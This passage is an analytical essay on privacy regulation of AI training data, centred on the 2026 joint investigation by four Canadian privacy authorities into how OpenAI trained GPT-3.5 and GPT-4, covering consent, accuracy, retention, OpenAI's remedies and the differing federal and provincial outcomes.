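Another proposal is to regulate the use of data more and their collection less. In 2013, the legal scholar Fred Cate, Peter Cullen of Microsoft and the Oxford professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger proposed rewriting the 1980 Guidelines along these lines. They wanted to rely less on notice and consent at the time of collection and to make organisations responsible for weighing the benefits and harms of each use. The proposal suits AI in some ways, since nobody can read a notice for every scraped page. Also, a translation tool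 and a tool for tracking individuals pose very different risks even if they were trained on the same text.

Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and two co-authors replied in 2014 that such a change would weaken people's control over their data and leave too much to the judgement of the organisations that profit from it. Collection also creates risks. Someone can steal a dataset before its owner has used it, and a trained model can reproduce personal data in ways that its developer did not intend. Because removing data from a finished model is difficult, rules that apply only to use may come too late. Regulating use therefore makes sense as an addition to limits on collection rather than a replacement for them.

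Developers can also replace some scraping with data-sharing agreements. *Rethinking AI data*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues for commercial and non-commercial data sharing, partly because websites are putting up barriers to scrapers and much valuable data is on private servers. Agreements make the origin of data easier to trace and can limit how developers use it. Agreements alone do not resolve the privacy concerns, because a publisher that licenses its archive cannot consent for the people its articles describe.

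## How Canadian regulators judged the training of ChatGPT

On 6 May 2026, four Canadian privacy enforcement authorities concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it trained the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. The four were the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (the federal office), its counterparts in British Columbia and Alberta, and Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information (the Quebec commission). Each of these three provinces has its own privacy law for the private sector. The authorities applied Canadian statutes, not the Guidelines, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had observed the OECD's principles.

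The findings can still be compared with the Guidelines because the federal statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), incorporates the Canadian code whose drafters started from the OECD text. PIPEDA's Principle 4.6, for example, closely follows the wording of paragraph 8 of the Guidelines in requiring data to be "as accurate, complete, and up-to-date as is necessary" for their purpose. Principles 4.8 on openness and 4.9 on individual access correspond to paragraphs 12 and 13. But section 5(3), which limits organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, has no exact equivalent in the Guidelines.

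### The investigation

The federal office announced its investigation on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. Someone had complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal data without consent. In May the office closed that complaint and opened a broader joint investigation with the three provinces. The full findings are in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

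The authorities investigated only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that powered ChatGPT when the investigation began. They studied written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviewed employees in San Francisco, in Canada and online, and tested the models as ordinary users between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI did not let them inspect its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Much of the evidence about the training data therefore comes from the company. For example, the authorities report that over 99% of the pre-training data came from scraping publicly accessible websites. This figure is based on OpenAI's statement that licensed datasets made up less than 1%, which they could not verify.

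OpenAI also disputed the authorities' jurisdiction over anything it did before releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had no office or staff in Canada at the time. The authorities answered that OpenAI had already used data about people in Canada to develop ChatGPT and still kept those datasets.

The investigation covered seven issues. The table matches each with the closest part of the Guidelines.

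| Issue | Paragraph of the Guidelines | Main finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate purpose | 7 | The purpose was legitimate, but OpenAI collected too much from websites and licensed sources |
| Consent | 7 and 10 | OpenAI lacked valid consent for scraped data and, for at least some users, for chats |
| Openness | 12 | OpenAI described its sources too vaguely |
| Accuracy | 8 | OpenAI had not measured how accurate the models were about people |
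| Access, correction and deletion | 13 | People could exercise these rights only in part |
| Retention | None | OpenAI had no finished retention policy at release |
| Accountability | 14 and 15 | OpenAI released ChatGPT without first dealing with known risks |

The Quebec commission made no finding on openness or accuracy, because Quebec's law treats both differently.

### A legitimate purpose but too much data

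All four authorities accepted that developing and running ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, and that the models were generally effective at tasks such as translating and summarising text. The Quebec commission also accepted that, without examples of how personal data fit into sentences, a model could not respond properly to many requests, or recognise and refuse requests for private information.

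The authorities then considered whether OpenAI could have trained the models in a less intrusive way at a comparable cost, and whether the benefits outweighed the loss of privacy. The training data contained trillions of words. OpenAI had removed some types of website, including those with adult or pirated content and, for GPT-4, those that compile records about individuals. It had not removed social media or websites aimed at children. The authorities concluded that the data must have included medical details, opinions about other people and information about children.

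OpenAI said it was looking for varied text and collected personal data only incidentally. It said it converted the text into tokens and did not build profiles of anyone, and argued that no less intrusive method could produce a highly capable model. It cited as evidence a Google experiment with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence a model. Google's model, published in September 2025, performed about as well as models trained without the technique five years earlier.

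The authorities replied that OpenAI had since developed a filter that masks personal details in training data, so a less intrusive method would have been available with "innovation and forethought". This argument is weak, because a tool that OpenAI built later doesn't show what was feasible when it trained GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI was already excluding whole categories of website, so it could have excluded children's websites without any new technology. OpenAI said that models need informal exchanges to learn how people talk, but that hardly required it to keep every public forum and social media page.

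The authorities judged the use of chats more leniently. OpenAI used only a small subset of them, separated them from user accounts and removed some identifiers with another company's filter. It also told its reviewers to leave out anything that might be personal data. The filter missed opinions and personal characteristics, but the authorities accepted that the measures together reduced the risk enough to make the practice proportionate, which satisfied the test of appropriate purpose. OpenAI still needed consent, which is a separate requirement.

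### Why OpenAI lacked valid consent

OpenAI said it relied on implied consent for both scraped data and chats. For scraped data, it argued that training had large public benefits, that it could not identify and notify everyone affected, and that people expect less privacy for what they post publicly. It cited a 2025 Alberta court decision, which held that people who post online without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts.

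The guidelines of the federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices generally require organisations to get express consent if the data are sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. The three offices found that the scraped data included sensitive details and that people could not have expected the use. Some people had posted their texts years or decades before ChatGPT existed, and others had never posted anything but appeared in what someone else had written. The comparison with search engines helped OpenAI only a little, because a search engine directs readers to the original page, whereas ChatGPT produced new text that could contain invented claims about a person.

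The three statutes also exempt "publicly available" data from the consent requirement, but regulations define the term narrowly. British Columbia's list, for example, covers directories, registries and publications but not social media. The authorities therefore distinguished data that anyone can read from data that the law exempts. OpenAI did not rely on the exemption for its scraped data in general, though it argued that some licensed datasets, such as news archives, might qualify.

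The same three offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent to train on users' chats. New account holders saw a notice about training only once, and people who used the website without an account saw it only after they sent their first message. By October 2023, a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. The offices did not take this as agreement, partly because many users did not know about the option. Until April 2024, users who opted out in their settings also lost their chat history, although they could avoid this by contacting OpenAI or using an online form.

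The Quebec commission reached a different result on chats. It considered the notices sufficient for people who had an account or had downloaded the app, but not for those who used the free website without an account. It also applied a Quebec rule, in force since 22 September 2023, that a technological service must default to its most protective privacy settings. ChatGPT used chats for training unless users switched this off, so its default setting broke the rule even for users who had adequate notice.

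OpenAI also needed consent for disclosing personal data, which the models could do in their answers. It had trained them to refuse requests for private details such as home addresses, and said that in its own tests GPT-3.5 refused 98% of the time and GPT-4 100%. It offered nothing to corroborate these results, and had no measure of how often the models repeated opinions or rumours about people.

### Openness, accuracy and individual rights

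OpenAI told the public that it trained its models on publicly available information, licensed information and material from users and human trainers. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices considered this too vague, since readers might not realise that the description covered an old blog post or forum comment. OpenAI's privacy policy did not mention training until June 2023. The federal office demanded only a clear and reasonably detailed overview of the main categories of sources, not a list of every source.

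OpenAI's tests in subjects such as history and mathematics found that GPT-4 was about 70 to 80% accurate on average and that GPT-3.5 scored about 19 percentage points lower. These tests did not measure accuracy about people, and OpenAI confirmed that it had never assessed this in general. In one of the investigators' tests, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when they questioned it.

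PIPEDA does not require perfect accuracy. The offices explained that an error matters less in a wedding speech than in the assessment of a job application. Users therefore need to know how reliable the answers are, but OpenAI's general warning appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page. GPT-3.5 gave no sources, and GPT-4 gave them only when it searched the web. British Columbia's accuracy rule is narrower, so its office found a breach only where someone used an answer to make a decision about the person concerned or where OpenAI disclosed it to another organisation.

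Individuals also had trouble obtaining their data. Account holders could download their chats and account details, but some files were hard to open without technical skills. OpenAI gave access to training data only if it could link the data uniquely to the person, such as by an email address or telephone number. Otherwise it would say only whether the person's name appeared. People with common names therefore had little chance of finding out what information the data contained about them.

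If OpenAI could not correct a verified error by further training, it put the person's details on a blocklist, which stopped ChatGPT from displaying them. It said that making a model unlearn someone's data was not currently feasible, because each training step builds on all the earlier ones and there is no record of which text changed which parameter. It therefore responded to deletion requests by blocking the details in answers and filtering them out of future training. Canadian privacy laws contain no explicit general right to deletion, but people can withdraw consent, and organisations may not keep data longer than they need it. The authorities accepted that the technical difficulties were real but found that OpenAI had not done enough, given how much personal data it had chosen to collect.

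### Retention and accountability

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set retention periods for various types of data but released the models before it had completed a formal policy. It had no retention schedule for scraped data, which it kept "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models". Under this rule, a company that keeps developing new models could keep the data indefinitely. The Guidelines contain no express limit on retention, and the OECD has discussed this gap but not closed it.

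The authorities acknowledged that OpenAI had policies and structures for protecting personal data, but found it had failed on accountability. It had collected data about millions of people in Canada without valid consent, then released ChatGPT without knowing how accurate it was about individuals and without a retention policy. OpenAI corrected systematic errors only after they were discovered.

As evidence, the authorities quoted an OpenAI cofounder's account of the launch: "Our biggest concern was around factuality, because the model likes to fabricate things." The cofounder said the company released ChatGPT after limited evaluations found it somewhat more factual and safe than other language models. But being better than other models does not make a chatbot accurate enough for questions about real people. A privacy management programme of the kind described in paragraph 15 would have required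 OpenAI to assess the risk of inaccurate answers about people before the release.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI maintained that it had complied with the law in most respects, but it made several changes during the investigation. It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and said it had applied its new safeguards throughout the training of ChatGPT's current models.

The main safeguard is a filter that masks names, telephone numbers and other details in scraped, licensed and chat data. According to OpenAI, the filter can distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, so it can hide a politician's home address but keep the office address. After further training on a public benchmark of artificial texts, it found 98 to 99% of the personal data, with a false positive rate of 3 to 6%. These results are good, but they come from OpenAI's own tests,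 and OpenAI still keeps the unfiltered data.

Other changes concern accuracy and individual rights. ChatGPT can now search the web and cite its sources, and OpenAI can prompt it to do so when someone has asked for a correction. The company can also block a single false detail about a public figure without blocking everything else. It adopted formal retention policies and began publishing tests of its models' accuracy about people. In one test without web access, accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70% across several models. For GPT-5-Thinking, a later model, OpenAI reported error rates of 1.0% with web access and 3.7% without it on biographies of notable people. These figures are weak evidence of accuracy about private individuals, because a model has seen much less text about them.

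OpenAI also made commitments with deadlines counted from 6 May 2026:

- Immediately: publish a blog post in English and French about its privacy practices, and promote it in the Canadian media.
- By 6 August 2026: explain its training sources more fully, and show people without an account the notice about training before their first message.
- By 6 November 2026: make data exports easier to read and explain how to challenge them, report on safeguards for retired datasets, and test a measure that makes models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives.

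Both deadlines have passed, but the authorities' reports date from May and cannot show whether OpenAI met them. OpenAI also promised quarterly progress reports, but these go to the authorities rather than the public.

### Why the authorities reached different outcomes

The federal office declared all seven issues "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but its changes and commitments would address the problems. Dufresne, the federal commissioner, said in his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026) that his office would continue to monitor the company. The office can only make recommendations, whereas its provincial counterparts can issue orders.

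The federal office accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models. It reasoned that the filter reduces the risk and that more people now know how companies train AI. It acknowledged that the datasets would probably still include private individuals' data, some of it old or posted by others, but expected the amount to be small.

The British Columbia and Alberta offices could not follow this reasoning because their statutes define consent more precisely. In general, people must either have voluntarily given their data to the organisation for the purpose in question, or have received notice and a reasonable chance to decline. Neither was true of the people whose data OpenAI scraped. Greater public awareness and better safeguards do not change that, so both offices left the complaint unresolved. They declined to rule on later models they had not examined, but stated that OpenAI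 "cannot obtain" consent for scraped data under their laws, so it is hard to see how a later model trained on scraped personal data could comply.

The Quebec commission considered the issues of appropriate purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but consent and retention unresolved. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* mentions only consent as unresolved for Quebec, but the longer overview includes retention. The commission accepted that people who publish something online may know that others could reuse it, but objected that OpenAI had not checked each source of scraped data to see whether people had received proper information or given consent where the law required it. OpenAI had also invoked an exception for journalistic, historical and genealogical material. The commission agreed that this might cover some news archives, but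 not everything on the web. It has asked for further changes and may still issue orders.

The legal scholar Teresa Scassa published a first assessment, *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026), the same day. She wrote that implied consent can be a convenient fiction but that in this case it "moves closer to fantasy". In her view, the federal office used implied consent as a substitute for "legitimate interests", the European legal basis that PIPEDA lacks. She blamed the outdated law more than the office, and saw real value in a negotiated solution that improves privacy and probably avoids litigation.

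Her criticism of implied consent is convincing. Wider knowledge of AI cannot show that someone agreed to the use of a post from 2010 or of a stranger's comments about them, though it may change what people expect when they post today. The federal office was in effect weighing OpenAI's interests against the remaining risk to individuals. A law that explicitly allowed this test could also set conditions for it.

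Scassa also observed that the joint investigation, which was supposed to promote a common approach across Canada, had exposed the differences between the laws. Quebec's is the only one of the four that legislators have recently modernised, and she considered it the least favourable to OpenAI. She said this could mean that Quebec protects people better against new technologies, or that it has created unnecessary barriers to them. Both she and Dufresne called for reform of the federal law.
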